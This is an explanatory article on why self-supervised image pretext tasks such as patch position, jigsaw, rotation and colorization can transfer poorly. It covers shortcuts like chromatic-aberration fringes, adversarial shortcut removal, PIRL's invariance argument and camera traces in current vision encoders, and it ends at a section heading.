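# Why self-supervised pretext tasks can fail to transfer

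## What a pretext task is and what counts as poor transfer

Self-supervised learning trains a neural network without human labels. Instead, a program computes the training targets from the data itself. Researchers call the artificial problem these targets define a pretext task. In one well-known example, the program rotates each photograph by a random multiple of 90 degrees, and the network learns to predict the angle. The task is called a pretext because predicting the angle is not the real goal. *A Survey on Self-supervised Learning* (Gui, Chen and colleagues, 2023) explains that the task is only a means of getting a good pretrained model.

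Pretext tasks are attractive because they use unlabeled data, which is often easy to collect. Gui and colleagues give the example of mammograms, which routine examinations produce in large numbers, while radiologists have to mark every suspicious spot by hand. If a network could learn most of what it needs from the unmarked scans, a small marked set might be enough to teach it the rest. This sometimes works, but Teng, Huang and He (2021) note in *Can Pretext-Based Self-Supervised Learning Be Boosted by Downstream Data?* that features from an inappropriate pretext task may fail to transfer to the downstream task, the one of real interest.

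### Two steps and the hope that links them

The procedure described in *Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (Ericsson, Gouk and colleagues, 2021) starts with a large unlabelled dataset and a small labelled one. A program turns the unlabelled data into pairs (x, z), where x is an input, perhaps altered, and z is a computed target. The network has two parts. The encoder h turns x into a vector of numbers, called its representation or features, and a small output module k, called the head, predicts z from this vector. Training adjusts both parts to minimise the average error between k(h(x)) and z.

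In the second step, the researcher discards k, keeps the encoder h, attaches a new head g and trains g(h(x)) to predict the human labels y. The encoder may have hundreds of millions of weights and the new head far fewer, so a small labelled set can be enough.

Teng and colleagues write the procedure as two regressions, the first fitting a function ψ(x) to z and the second fitting a linear map from ψ(x) to y. The weak point is that the first regression doesn't use y, so any connection between z and y has to come from the choice of task.

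The designers of the early image tasks argued that the tasks were too hard to solve without understanding the picture. Doersch, Gupta and Efros (2015), in *Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning by Context Prediction*, trained a network to work out where one patch of a photo lies relative to another. They hypothesised that "doing well on this task requires understanding scenes and objects", since placing an ear relative to an eye, for example, depends on knowing how a head is arranged. Gidaris, Singh and Komodakis (2018), in *Unsupervised Representation Learning by Predicting Image Rotations*, went further, claiming that it is essentially impossible to recognise rotations well without first learning to recognise classes of objects and their parts. As some evidence for this, they showed that their network's activations were strongest around eyes, noses, tails and heads, roughly the regions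 that a network trained on object labels relied on.

But the argument holds only if the network has no easier way to get the answer and the downstream task can use the features that produce it. In *Unsupervised Learning of Visual Representations by Solving Jigsaw Puzzles*, Noroozi and Favaro (2016) identified the risk of easier solutions, which they called shortcuts, in their own task. If each photo supplied only one puzzle, the network could learn to associate each tile's appearance with a fixed position, and its features would carry no meaning beyond that position.

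### How four image tasks make their labels

All four of the classic image tasks get their labels from a few lines of code.

In the relative patch position task, Doersch and colleagues cut a 96-by-96-pixel patch from a photo and a second patch from one of the eight positions around it. The network receives only these two patches and outputs a probability for each of the eight positions. The label is the position the second patch came from.

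The jigsaw task of Noroozi and Favaro divides a photo into a three-by-three grid and shuffles the nine tiles. Nine tiles have 362,880 possible orders, so the program picks one from a fixed list of 1,000. The label is that order's position on the list.

Colorization splits a colour photo into lightness and colour. In *Colorful Image Colorization*, Zhang, Isola and Efros (2016) trained a network to predict the colour of every pixel, as one of 313 colour bins, from the lightness alone. They reasoned that recognizing what is in the photo would help, because grass is typically green and the sky typically blue.

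Rotation prediction is the simplest example. Gidaris and colleagues rotated each photo by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees and trained a network to predict the angle of each copy. The loss for one photo is the negative log of the probability the network assigned to the correct angle, averaged over the four copies.

### Measuring the features

One of two common ways to test a pretrained encoder is a linear probe, which freezes the encoder and trains a single linear layer on top, so that each class score is a weighted sum of the features. A linear layer can do little by itself, so if it tells cats from buses, the features must already separate the two in a way that a linear layer can easily use. Researchers often probe several depths of the network and report the best one.

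Fine-tuning starts from the pretrained weights and trains the whole network, including the encoder, on the downstream labels. Ericsson and colleagues associate probes with cases where labels are very scarce. Fine-tuning suits cases where there are enough labels to refine every weight, or where the pretext task is a poor match for the downstream one. In *Scaling and Benchmarking Self-Supervised Visual Representation Learning* (2019), Goyal, Mahajan and colleagues distrusted full fine-tuning as a measure of features because the score also depends on how well the weights work as a starting point and how the researcher runs the optimisation.

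Either score means little without a baseline. The supervised baseline is the same network pretrained on human labels, usually those of ImageNet, a collection of 1.28 million photos in 1,000 classes. A probe can also be compared with the random-feature baseline, a lower one that uses the features of an untrained network. For fine-tuning, the lower baseline is training from scratch, starting with random weights.

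### The size of the gap

*Self-Supervised Learning of Pretext-Invariant Representations* (Misra and van der Maaten, 2019) collected probe results for three of the four tasks on ResNet-50, a convolutional network with about 25.6 million weights. The paper proposes a rival method that trains the features to ignore the transformation. Its encoders were all trained on ImageNet photos, the three pretext encoders without labels, and the probe then classified images into 1,000 classes. The last row of the table comes from Goyal and colleagues, who ran the same kind of probe on an untrained ResNet-50.

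| Pretraining | ImageNet top-1 accuracy (%) | Points below supervised |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised, human labels | 75.9 | – |
| Rotation | 48.9 | 27.0 |
| Jigsaw | 45.7 | 30.2 |
| Colorization | 39.6 | 36.3 |
| None (random features) | 13.7 | 62.2 |

The best of the three handcrafted tasks closes a bit more than half of the distance between random features and supervised ones. The comparison favours the supervised network, which trained on the same labels that the probe tests. On Places205, a set of scene photographs that none of these encoders trained on, Misra and van der Maaten report 51.5% for the supervised network, 41.4% for rotation and 37.5% for colorization. The gap there is smaller, but still at least ten points.

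Fine-tuning further shrinks the gap between supervised and pretext-task pretraining. When Misra and van der Maaten fine-tuned for object detection on Pascal VOC, a benchmark with twenty kinds of object, supervised pretraining scored 52.6 in average precision, jigsaw 48.9 and rotation 46.3. This also reverses the earlier order of jigsaw and rotation. People still disagree about which kind of test should count for more.

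### Three things "poor transfer" can mean

Writers may mean any of three different things when they say a pretext task "failed to transfer", and a task can fail by one standard while doing well by another.

In the mildest sense, poor transfer means that the features perform worse than the supervised baseline. Nearly every handcrafted image task fell short in this way on ImageNet classification, including some that people rightly counted as successes at the time. For example, pretraining helped Doersch and colleagues' patch-position network reach a mean average precision of 46.3 on Pascal VOC detection, compared with 39.8 for the same design trained from scratch, but a detector pretrained on ImageNet's million labelled photos reached 54.2.

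Falling below another pretext task is a separate problem. Neither task uses labels in pretraining, so the question is why one label-free signal works better than another, as rotation beats colorization by about nine points in the table above. The order is not specific to ResNet-50. Gidaris and colleagues compared linear probes on AlexNet, an older and smaller network, and the best layers reached 38.7% for rotation, 34.0% for jigsaw and 31.5% for colorization.

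In the severe case, a pretrained network does no better than if it had skipped pretraining. If pretraining makes the downstream result worse, this is called negative transfer. Negative transfer is rarer than the milder failures, and the evidence for it depends heavily on how carefully the baseline was set up. Gidaris and colleagues' AlexNet comparison includes inpainting, a task in which the network fills in a missing region of a photo. Inpainting's best layer reached 21.0%, against 17.1% for plain random features, so it seems to have taught the network something. But random features reached 24.5% when the untrained weights were rescaled using data, and they beat inpainting at all five layers. The rescaled random network also beat inpainting after fine-tuning on Pascal VOC segmentation, scoring 32.6 against 29.7 on a measure of the overlap between predicted and true regions.

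Goyal and colleagues also found that colorization transferred poorly to a geometric task, estimating which way each surface in an indoor photo faces. After pretraining on ImageNet photos, the colorization network got 30.2% of pixels within 11.25 degrees of the true direction, compared with 37.9% for a network trained from scratch. The comparison favored the scratch network, which was trained in full for 400 epochs (passes through the data), while the pretrained networks were trained only from the last stage onwards, for 150 epochs. Supervised ImageNet features also did worse than the scratch network under those restrictions, at 36.1%, so the frozen layers probably explain part of the deficit. They can't explain all of it, because jigsaw features reached 41.2% under the same restrictions.

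### What vision encoders train on now

The four handcrafted tasks no longer lead the field. According to *DIME* (2026), self-supervised pretraining for images now has two main paradigms, consistency across views and prediction of missing content. A view is a randomly altered copy of an image, such as a crop. In the version that *PoseBench* (2026) describes, a student network learns to match a teacher network's output on different crops of the same image. Masked prediction hides a large part of the image and trains the network to fill it in. The target can be raw pixels or the features that a second encoder computes for the hidden regions, as in I-JEPA, one of the methods compared in *A Controlled Study of Self-Supervised Image and Video Pretraining under Limited Resources* (2026). Masked prediction descends from inpainting, which did worse than rescaled random features on AlexNet. The choice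 of target still matters a good deal. In *Self-Distillation of Hidden Layers for Masked Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2026), a linear probe for scene segmentation scored 24.7 on features from pixel reconstruction and 30.9 on features from a new method with hidden-layer targets, using the same architecture and ImageNet photos.

Meta's DINOv2 combined view matching with masked prediction. Its successor, DINOv3, scaled this approach to 7 billion weights and, according to *UltraBench 2* (2026), 1.689 billion images from public Instagram posts. In *DINOv3*, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) report a mean average precision of 66.1 on the COCO detection benchmark and a segmentation score of 63.0 on ADE20K, both with the encoder frozen and both ahead of specialised systems that fine-tune everything. On ImageNet probes, self-supervised encoders have now reached the same plateau as supervised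 ones, closing the 27-point gap of 2019. They still sometimes fall short on unusual images. In *Rethinking Transfer Learning for Industrial Inspection* (2026), smaller networks distilled from DINOv3 did worse on X-ray images than networks with supervised ImageNet pretraining, whether or not the encoder was frozen.

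## Patch position: solving the task from camera artefacts

When Doersch, Gupta and Efros designed the patch-position task in 2015, they expected the network to learn shortcuts and blocked the ones they could think of. The network still learned to solve the task from camera artefacts.

Their network runs the two patches through identical stacks of layers and merges the results only near the end, so just two layers process both patches together. That leaves little room for comparing the patches directly. The network has to use most of its layers to describe each patch separately, and Doersch and colleagues hoped to reuse these descriptions.

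The obvious risk was that if the patches touched, a skyline running from one into the other would reveal their relative position, and the network wouldn't need to recognise anything. "Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning by Context Prediction" therefore left a gap of 48 pixels between patches, half the width of a patch. Long lines can still cross a gap, so it also shifted each patch at random by up to 7 pixels in each direction.

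### Colour fringes

These precautions failed because lenses focus different wavelengths slightly differently, an effect called chromatic aberration. In some cameras, this shrinks one colour channel (commonly green) towards the centre of the image. Sharp edges then have thin green and magenta fringes, and the direction of the colour shift depends on where the edge lies in the photo. Green is shifted slightly down and to the right in a patch from the upper left, and slightly up and to the left in a patch from the lower right.

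A network that detects these fringes can work out roughly where each patch lay in the photo, and from that, the patches' relative position. The gap between patches doesn't prevent this, because the fringes are inside each patch and a shift of 7 pixels barely changes its position.

Doersch and colleagues noticed the problem while checking which patches their network treated as similar. For some query patches, the closest matches came from the same position in other photos, whatever those photos showed. To confirm this, they trained a separate network to predict the absolute coordinates of a single patch. It wasn't very accurate overall, but on the 10% of images where it did best, its root-mean-square error was 0.255, compared with 0.371 for always guessing the centre. Selecting the best tenth makes any predictor look better, so the stronger evidence is that the error on the top tenth rose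 to 0.321 when they suppressed the green-magenta signal.

In *Dissecting Image Crops*, Van Hoorick and Vondrick (2020) later ran a more direct test. They divided uncropped Flickr photos into a four-by-four grid and trained a network to predict which cell a small patch came from. It was right about 21% of the time, against 6% for chance, and did best on detailed patches with visible fringes. Accuracy rose when they slightly shrank the green channel of the test photos. Vignetting, the slight darkening of a photo towards its edges, also helped the network.

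Doersch and colleagues tried two remedies. The first, projection, treats each pixel as a vector of red, green and blue values and subtracts its component along the magenta–green axis a = [−1, 2, −1]. This is the same as multiplying every pixel by B = I − aᵀa/(aaᵀ). Pure green (0, 1, 0) becomes the grey (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) and magenta (1, 0, 1) becomes the grey (2/3, 2/3, 2/3), while the difference between red and blue does not change. The second, colour dropping, keeps one randomly chosen channel of each patch and replaces the other two with faint noise.

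The network that used colour dropping reached 46.3 on Pascal VOC detection and the one that used projection reached 45.7, so the choice hardly mattered. The detection results don't include a network trained with the fringes left in, so they show that pretraining worked after the fix but not how much damage the fringes would have done.

### What counts as a shortcut

Later designers of pretext tasks looked for similar cues in their own tasks and found many. In rotation prediction, a network can infer the angle from the text in logos and watermarks. Jigsaw puzzles also have low-level cues.

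The method used to shrink an image can also leave a trace. In *Representation Learning by Learning to Count*, Noroozi, Pirsiavash and Favaro (2017) trained a network to make its output vectors for the four quarters of a photo add up to its vector for a half-size copy of the whole photo, as they would if the vectors counted objects or parts. If the network can tell a shrunken image from a cropped one, it can satisfy this rule with simple colour or texture statistics, scaled differently in the two cases. The network could tell them apart, since one trained with only Lanczos shrinking had an error of 0.19 on images shrunk the same way and 1.02 on images shrunk by linear interpolation. When they mixed four methods at random during training, the error was between 0.29 and 0.37, and VOC detection reached 51.4, against 49.2 for the best single method.

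Compression also leaves traces. *Sparse in Space and Time* (2022) describes a video format whose artefacts recur at regular intervals, in one example every twelfth frame. A network that has to predict when a clip starts can use this pattern, and converting the video to another format does not remove it.

A shortcut can be a useful feature, although the famous examples are useless artefacts. Minderer, Bachem and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic Shortcut Removal for Self-Supervised Representation Learning*, define shortcuts by the pretext task alone, as "easily learnable features that are predictive of the pretext label" and that let the network stop learning once it has found them. They chose this definition because whoever pretrains an encoder usually doesn't know what people will use it for. A watermark, for example, is irrelevant to classifying animals but essential to detecting watermarks.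 A dog's eyes are a shortcut for predicting rotation because they make it easy to tell which way up a photo is, but they also help in recognising dogs.

Colour fringes can help with a downstream task, detecting cropped photos, for instance to expose misleading news pictures. Van Hoorick and Vondrick's full system combined small patches, where lens traces show, with a thumbnail of the whole photo, and was right 86% of the time. With the patches alone, accuracy was 77%. Sixteen people who judged 100 of the photos by eye were right 67% of the time.

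### Planting a shortcut and removing it

Minderer and colleagues measured the harm a shortcut can do by adding artificial ones to CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, with rotation prediction as the pretext task. When the network was trained on clean images, a linear probe of its features classified 81.8% of test images correctly. With a small arrow in a corner of every image, accuracy fell to 17.8%, not far above the 10% expected from guessing. The arrow reveals the rotation angle, so the network can solve the pretext task while learning almost nothing about the objects. Shifting the colour channels to imitate chromatic aberration reduced accuracy to 19.3%.

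This is close to a worst case, since the planted cue was in every image. Real fringes vary from lens to lens, and many high-end cameras correct them almost completely.

Minderer and colleagues then tried to remove the planted cues automatically. They assumed that the features a network exploits first are also the easiest ones for an opponent to spoil. Their opponent is a second, smaller network, which they call a lens (it has nothing to do with the camera's). It takes an image x and outputs a slightly altered image x′ of the same size, and the encoder then trains on x′ to solve the pretext task as usual. Meanwhile, the lens trains to minimise its own loss:

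L_lens = L_adv + λ · L_rec

The adversarial term L_adv is the negative of the pretext loss, so it falls as the encoder does worse. For tasks with a fixed set of answers, another version pushes the encoder towards the answer to which it currently assigns the lowest probability. The reconstruction term L_rec is the sum of squared pixel differences between x and x′. Without it, the lens could blank out the image. The weight λ sets how heavily each change is penalised, so the lens lowers its total loss most by altering the few pixels that help the encoder most, such as those of the arrow.

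With the lens, downstream accuracy rose from 17.8% to 76.8% for the arrow and from 19.3% to 73.5% for the shifted channels, recovering most but not all of the loss.

Under their definition of a shortcut, a removed feature could still be useful downstream, so they ran each downstream image through the encoder twice, with and without the lens, and joined the two sets of features. For a fair comparison, they gave the baseline two copies of its ordinary features.

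### Gains on real photos

Minderer and colleagues then pretrained on ImageNet with three familiar pretext tasks and a fourth, Exemplar. Exemplar trains the network to give similar features to several altered copies of the same photo and different features to other photos. The table gives the top-1 accuracy of a linear probe on ImageNet and on the scene photos of Places205.

| Pretext task | ImageNet, no lens (%) | ImageNet, lens (%) | Places205, no lens (%) | Places205, lens (%) |
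|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 46.6 | 48.6 | 39.2 | 40.6 |
| Exemplar | 43.7 | 46.1 | 41.2 | 42.4 |
| Patch position | 40.2 | 42.1 | 41.1 | 42.4 |
| Jigsaw | 37.2 | 40.9 | 39.0 | 40.9 |

The lens raised scores in all eight comparisons, by 1.2 to 3.7 points. It also beat a standard one-step adversarial method, which changes the pixels slightly in the direction that raises the loss. That method raised scores on ImageNet but lowered the Places205 score for Exemplar and, very slightly, for jigsaw.

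The baseline for these gains already included the hand-made preprocessing that the original designers recommended. The gains are still small next to the gap of roughly 30 points between pretext tasks and supervised pretraining in Misra and van der Maaten's comparison. Either shortcuts explain only a modest part of that gap, or the lens removes only some of them. The lens does incur a large squared-error penalty for removing some cues.

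The lens could replace some of the hand-made steps. When Minderer and colleagues left out random conversion to greyscale, the lens at least made up for it in every task that normally uses that step, and Exemplar did better without the step than with it. On patch position, they also removed the other steps one by one. The lens could partly replace the random shifting of patches. Colour standardisation rescales the colours of each patch separately, and the lens could not replace it, probably because changing the colour of a whole patch incurs a large pixel penalty.

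The altered images also show which cues help solve each task. For patch position, the lens mostly changed colour fringes at high-contrast edges, the same cue that Doersch and colleagues had found by hand. For rotation, it concealed watermarks and altered the heads and feet of animals. When λ was high, so that changes were heavily penalised, it altered the eyes and nose first, and it altered the legs only at lower values.

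The lens had more to correct in less tidy data. Frames from YouTube videos contain credits, station logos and black bars, and rotation pretraining on a million such frames gave worse features than pretraining on ImageNet. Using the lens closed about half of this gap on ImageNet classification.

SimCLR, a view-matching method from 2020, scored 68.9% on the ImageNet probe without the lens and lower with every setting of it. The lens had mostly learned to blur the images and weaken their colours, which SimCLR's own augmentations already do. It did change the features, however. On test images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, the share of decisions that followed shape rose from 29% to over 40%. The average score after fine-tuning on a benchmark of 19 varied tasks rose from 48.8 to 51.5, although the score on natural photos fell by about a point.

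### The cost of removing cues

Every remedy so far discards part of the image, and Keshav and Delattre (2020) argue in *Self-supervised visual feature learning with curriculum* that removing shortcuts often removes semantically valuable information too. They tested a compromise on a four-piece jigsaw task, starting with no random shifting of the pieces and increasing it gradually, so that the network could learn from intact images first. The downstream classifier learned faster with features trained on this schedule, but the test covered only one pretext task on the STL-10 image collection.

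The stronger evidence concerns colour. Mundhenk, Ho and Chen (2017), in *Improvements to context based self-supervised learning*, point out that a network that sees only one colour channel at a time can't learn which colours occur together. This limitation should matter most for birds, because colour pattern is one of the main ways to tell species apart, so they added a dataset of bird species to their tests.

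Their alternative is chroma blurring, which separates each photo into brightness and colour, blurs only the colour with a 13-by-13-pixel filter, and recombines them. This smears the fringes but keeps the outlines sharp, and people can hardly see the difference because human eyes are poor at fine colour detail. Compared with a patch-position baseline that used colour dropping, blurring raised accuracy after fine-tuning from 62.3% to 64.3% on birds and from 79.9% to 80.8% on car models. On VOC classification, mean average precision rose from 63.6 to 65.0. The largest gain was on birds, as expected if the objection is right.

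Mundhenk and colleagues also weakened the cue without altering any colours. They turned some photos upside down and required the network to report whether a photo was upside down as well as how its patches were arranged. A fringe that normally indicates the upper left corner then indicates the lower right corner half of the time, so the fringe alone is no longer enough to locate a patch. The change improved all three scores again, by 0.9 to 2.2 points, but some of the gain may come from giving the network an extra task.

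Colour dropping can cause a different problem when one network trains on several pretext tasks at once. In *Multi-task Self-Supervised Visual Learning*, Doersch and Zisserman (2017) worried that a network could recognise patch-position images by their noise-filled channels and learn separate features for them. They switched that task to greyscale images, which removes colour altogether but matches the input used for colorization.

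Results from Noroozi and colleagues' counting task give some idea of how the benefit of colour compares with the harm from the fringes. VOC detection scored 48.2 after pretraining on colour images only, 50.4 on greyscale only and 51.4 on a mixture with one third in colour. These results support the objection that removing all colour hurts performance, since greyscale alone scored about a point below the mixture, but colour alone scored about three points below it.

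### Camera traces in current encoders

Few people still pretrain on patch position, but newer encoders can still encode traces of the camera and of image processing. Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025), in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, examined 47 frozen encoders. They changed the compression, sharpening or size of ImageNet photos and trained a linear classifier to predict the setting from the features alone. On encoders trained to match images with captions, such as OpenAI's CLIP, its accuracy could exceed 80% for all three. The classifier could also predict the camera's manufacturer better than chance, even after they masked 95% of each photo to hide its content. Its accuracy was above 20% for every caption-trained encoder and above 30% for some, compared with 11% for guessing among the nine manufacturers.

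These traces can interfere with recognition. Ramos and colleagues photographed 730 objects and scenes with both a modern smartphone and an older digital camera, then used one photo to search for the other. When the rest of the collection came from the same type of camera as the query photo, some encoders that had been nearly perfect found the right match less than 85% of the time.

The self-supervised encoders in the study, including DINO and DINOv2, were generally the least sensitive. Ramos and colleagues suspected that the heavy augmentations used to train these encoders were responsible. Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues tested this in *Invisible Shortcuts* (2026) on a ResNet-50 trained with ImageNet labels. Adding colour shifts, blur and greyscale conversion, the combination DINOv2 uses, greatly reduced the network's sensitivity to both processing and camera traces. It also raised accuracy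 on sketches from 26.4% to 30.0%.

Stojnić and colleagues also tested where the traces come from, with an experiment similar to the planted arrow. They assigned each ImageNet class one of 22 compression settings and recompressed the photos, varying the share that got their class's setting. As this share rose, the network's features recorded compression more strongly, and at high shares its accuracy on ordinary test photos fell. The features also recorded resizing and camera make more strongly, although the experiment did not tie these to the classes. Real collections contain weaker links of this kind. For example, photos with captions about football tend to be taken at longer focal lengths than photos of plots of land.

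This explanation fits encoders trained on labels or captions better than self-supervised ones, which use neither. For the DINO family, Stojnić and colleagues suggest that the traces help the models match views, presumably because two crops of one photo share the same camera and compression.

They also trained a linear layer that can be added to a finished encoder and works much like Minderer's lens. It learns to keep the features close to the originals while making a photo's compression setting hard to predict from them. Removing the compression signal reduced the other traces too. Accuracy on unusual test images often improved, with the largest gains for the most sensitive encoders, but sometimes fell for DINOv2, which had less to remove. However, networks with strong compression traces were better at telling AI-generated images from real photographs.

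## Jigsaw puzzles: features that record the shuffling

In the patch-position task, features suffered because the network found an easier way to the answer. In the jigsaw task, even a network that solves the puzzles by recognising the parts of objects might learn features that transfer badly, because it has to output how a program shuffled the tiles, which has nothing to do with what the photo shows.

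### How the puzzle works

Noroozi and Favaro designed the jigsaw task partly to fix a weakness of the patch-position task. Two patches often don't contain enough information to determine their relative position, for example when both show similar texture. In the jigsaw task, the network receives all nine tiles, and no two can occupy the same position, so it can rule out many more arrangements.

Noroozi and Favaro processed the nine tiles separately until the late layers, as in the patch-position network. When the tiles are stacked into one input with 27 colour channels, the network tends to solve the puzzle by comparing textures near the tile borders, which doesn't require any understanding of the object. In their design, which they called the context-free network, nine copies of AlexNet's layers with shared weights each turn one tile into a vector of 512 numbers. The next layer takes the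 nine vectors joined end to end, and the last one gives a probability for each order on the list. Trained on ImageNet labels as a check, the network reached 57.1% top-1 accuracy, against 57.4% for AlexNet, with less than half as many weights.

To make a puzzle, the program crops a 225-pixel square from a photo, divides it into nine 75-pixel cells and takes a 64-pixel tile from a random spot in each cell. This leaves an average gap of 11 pixels between neighbouring tiles.

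If two orders on the list differ only by a swap of two tiles, and both tiles show blue sky, no network can determine which order is right. To avoid such pairs, the program starts the list with a random order and repeatedly adds the one that differs in the most places from those already chosen. During training, each photo appears in about 69 puzzles, which prevents the network from tying a tile's appearance to one position.

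Noroozi and Favaro tested these choices by fine-tuning for object detection on Pascal VOC. Training with 1,000 orders that differed in eight of the nine places on average gave a mean average precision of 53.2, compared with 50.2 when the 1,000 orders differed in only about four places. Training with 35 to 100 very different orders gave between 52.4 and 52.8, and training with ten or fewer gave less than 50. They concluded that "a good self-supervised task is neither simple nor ambiguous".

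The precautions against shortcuts mattered even more. In a separate comparison, the score was 52.6 with all the precautions, 47.7 without the gaps between tiles, and 43.5 without standardising the brightness and contrast of each tile.

These were good results for their time. The 53.2 on detection was more than six points above patch position and within four points of the 56.8 for supervised pretraining. That gap was wider on VOC classification (67.6 against 78.2) and segmentation (37.6 against 48.0). These figures come from a later revision of the paper, which transferred the weights to a standard AlexNet, as the rival methods did. The version Noroozi and Favaro published in 2016 reported 51.8 for detection and 68.6 for classification.

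### The argument against covariant features

Misra and van der Maaten thought that the jigsaw task had a more basic flaw. Suppose t is a transformation such as a shuffle, I is a photo, Iᵗ is the transformed photo, and v(Iᵗ) is the vector of features that the encoder computes for it. Tasks like jigsaw and rotation train the encoder to minimise

ℓ_co = average over t and I of L_co( v(Iᵗ), z(t) )

where z(t) is some property of the transformation, here the position of the chosen order on the list, and L_co measures how badly a classifier predicts it from the features. The loss can only be low if the features change with t, which is what it means for features to be covariant. But a shuffled photo of a dog is still a photo of a dog. Misra and van der Maaten argued that features for recognition should therefore be invariant to t, and that the covariant loss pushes the encoder to keep information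 that recognition has no use for.

Their alternative keeps the shuffling and drops the prediction:

ℓ_inv = average over t and I of L( v(I), v(Iᵗ) )

Here L is low when the features of a photo and of its transformed copy agree. They called the method Pretext-Invariant Representation Learning, or PIRL. Agreement alone isn't enough, since an encoder that gave every photo the same vector would agree perfectly, so L also has to push different photos apart. It does this with a score between 0 and 1:

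h = exp(s(I, Iᵗ)/τ) / [ exp(s(I, Iᵗ)/τ) + Σ exp(s(Iᵗ, I′)/τ) ]

where s is the cosine similarity of two feature vectors, the sum runs over a sample of other photos I′, and τ = 0.07 is a constant that sharpens the differences. The loss is −log h for the matching pair plus −log(1 − h) for each pair made of the shuffled photo and another photo. Training lowers it by making the matching pair more alike and the other pairs less alike.

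The main experiments compared each photo with 32,000 others. Computing that many vectors afresh at each step would be too expensive, so the program stores a running average m(I) of each photo's past features and compares against those. The full loss has two parts:

L = λ · L_NCE( m(I), shuffled copy ) + (1 − λ) · L_NCE( m(I), intact copy )

L_NCE is the contrastive loss just described. The encoder processes the shuffled copy one tile at a time, as in the original jigsaw design. A linear layer then reduces the nine tile vectors, joined in random order, to 128 numbers. With λ = 0.5, the two parts of the loss count equally. With λ = 0, the shuffled copy drops out of the loss, and the method becomes the earlier NPID, which trains the encoder only to tell each photo from all the others.

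### PIRL's results and the control

The table compares pretraining methods on ResNet-50. The first three columns give the top-1 accuracy of a linear probe on ImageNet, Places205 and iNaturalist, which covers more than 8,000 species. The last column gives average precision on Pascal VOC detection after fine-tuning. NPID++ is Misra and van der Maaten's improved version of NPID, with more comparison photos and longer training.

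| Pretraining | ImageNet (%) | Places205 (%) | iNaturalist (%) | VOC detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jigsaw | 45.7 | 41.2 | 21.3 | 48.9 |
| NPID++ | 59.0 | 46.4 | 32.4 | 52.3 |
| PIRL | 63.6 | 49.8 | 34.1 | 54.0 |
| Supervised | 75.9 | 51.5 | 45.4 | 52.6 |

PIRL beat jigsaw by 17.9 points on ImageNet and by 5.1 on detection. It also beat supervised pretraining on detection, though supervised pretraining was slightly ahead, 81.1 to 80.7, on a looser score that accepts boxes that fit the object less closely. After fine-tuning on 1% of ImageNet's labels, PIRL had the right class among its top five predictions 57.2% of the time, compared with 45.3% for jigsaw and 22.0% for a network trained from scratch. With 10% of the labels, PIRL's lead over jigsaw shrank to 4.5 points.

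But PIRL differs from jigsaw both in training features to be invariant to the shuffling and in comparing each photo with thousands of others. NPID++ makes the same comparisons without the shuffling, so it separates the two effects. On ImageNet, moving from jigsaw to NPID++ gains 13.3 points, and adding invariance to the shuffling gains another 4.6, about a quarter of the total. Invariance accounts for a third of the gain on detection and less than a seventh on iNaturalist.

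So most of PIRL's advantage over jigsaw came from replacing the pretext task. This doesn't quite refute the argument for invariance, because NPID++ relies on invariance too. It matches each photo to a running average of earlier, randomly cropped, flipped and recoloured copies, so its features become insensitive to those changes. The control measures only the value of invariance to the shuffle. The jigsaw scores are also a little hard to compare with the others, since they come from an earlier model by Goyal and colleagues and not from a network trained on PIRL's schedule.

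In further experiments with shorter training schedules, Misra and van der Maaten found that ImageNet accuracy was quite sensitive to λ and peaked at 0.5, so PIRL did better with both parts of the loss than with either one alone. They also varied the number of tile orders. A jigsaw classifier needs an output for every order, so its last layer grows with the number of orders. PIRL doesn't predict the order, so it can use all 362,880. (The paper gives this number as 3.6 million, which is the count for ten tiles.) PIRL beat jigsaw at every setting and benefited particularly from using very many orders.

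The same method worked with rotation. A PIRL network trained to ignore rotations scored 60.2% on ImageNet, against 48.9% for a network trained to predict them. Jigsaw PIRL scored 62.2% on this shorter schedule, and combining the two transformations gave 63.1%. But rotation PIRL was only 1.2 points ahead of NPID++, so almost all of its gain over rotation prediction could come from the comparison with other photos. NPID++ trained for longer, so that gap probably understates what ignoring rotation adds.

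### The drop in the last layers

Linear probes at different depths of the networks give better evidence for the covariance argument. Misra and van der Maaten compared probes at each of ResNet-50's five stages. The table gives the probes' top-1 accuracy on ImageNet for the last four stages. The bottom row shows a network trained on the scene labels of Places205.

| Pretraining | Stage 2 (%) | Stage 3 (%) | Stage 4 (%) | Stage 5 (%) |
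|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jigsaw | 28.0 | 39.9 | 45.7 | 34.2 |
| NPID++ | 27.4 | 38.5 | 53.1 | 59.0 |
| PIRL | 30.0 | 40.1 | 56.6 | 63.6 |
| Places205 labels | 31.7 | 46.0 | 58.2 | 51.7 |

Jigsaw and PIRL features are about equally good up to the third stage. They differ in the fourth, and in the fifth, jigsaw loses 11.5 points while PIRL gains 7. The 45.7% usually quoted for jigsaw is its fourth-stage score. Features from the end of the network, where PIRL features are usually taken, score 34.2%. Misra and van der Maaten suggested that the last stage varies with the transformation and that nothing in the training encourages it to hold semantic information.

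In the bottom row, the network trained on scene labels also got 6.5 points worse at recognising objects in its last stage, although it wasn't trained to predict any transformation. On Places205 itself, its last stage was the best. The last layers of a network seem to specialise in whatever it was trained to output, which hurts when the downstream task is different. Jigsaw fits this pattern, and its larger drop may mean only that tile order is further from object classes than scene types are.

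Noroozi and Favaro had already concluded from an experiment with AlexNet that its fifth convolutional layer was starting to specialise in puzzles. They froze the pretrained layers up to a certain depth, retrained the rest on ImageNet labels and got 45.3% with four convolutional layers frozen but only 34.6% with all five. However, accuracy with random weights fell even more between the same two depths (from 27.1% to 12.0%), so a large part of the drop probably reflects how much any network gains from retraining its fifth layer.

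They also tested transfer in the opposite direction, which is less common. They froze the first four layers of an AlexNet trained on object labels and trained the rest to solve puzzles. It solved 83% of them, compared with 88% for the best network. Features learned for recognising objects are evidently useful for solving puzzles, more so than the reverse.

*Soft Equivariance Regularization for Invariant Self-Supervised Learning* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) supports the idea that depth matters. It adds a term to view-matching methods that makes features change predictably when the image is rotated by 90 degrees, flipped or rescaled. Applying the term closer to the output made the features change more predictably but lowered the ImageNet probe score. Applying it to a middle layer, and only the view-matching loss to the final one, raised the probe score of the view-matching method MoCo v3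 by 0.84 points and its detection score with a frozen encoder by 1.7. Moving the covariant part to a middle layer also improved two older methods that combine invariance with covariance.

### Whether predicting the shuffle has to hurt

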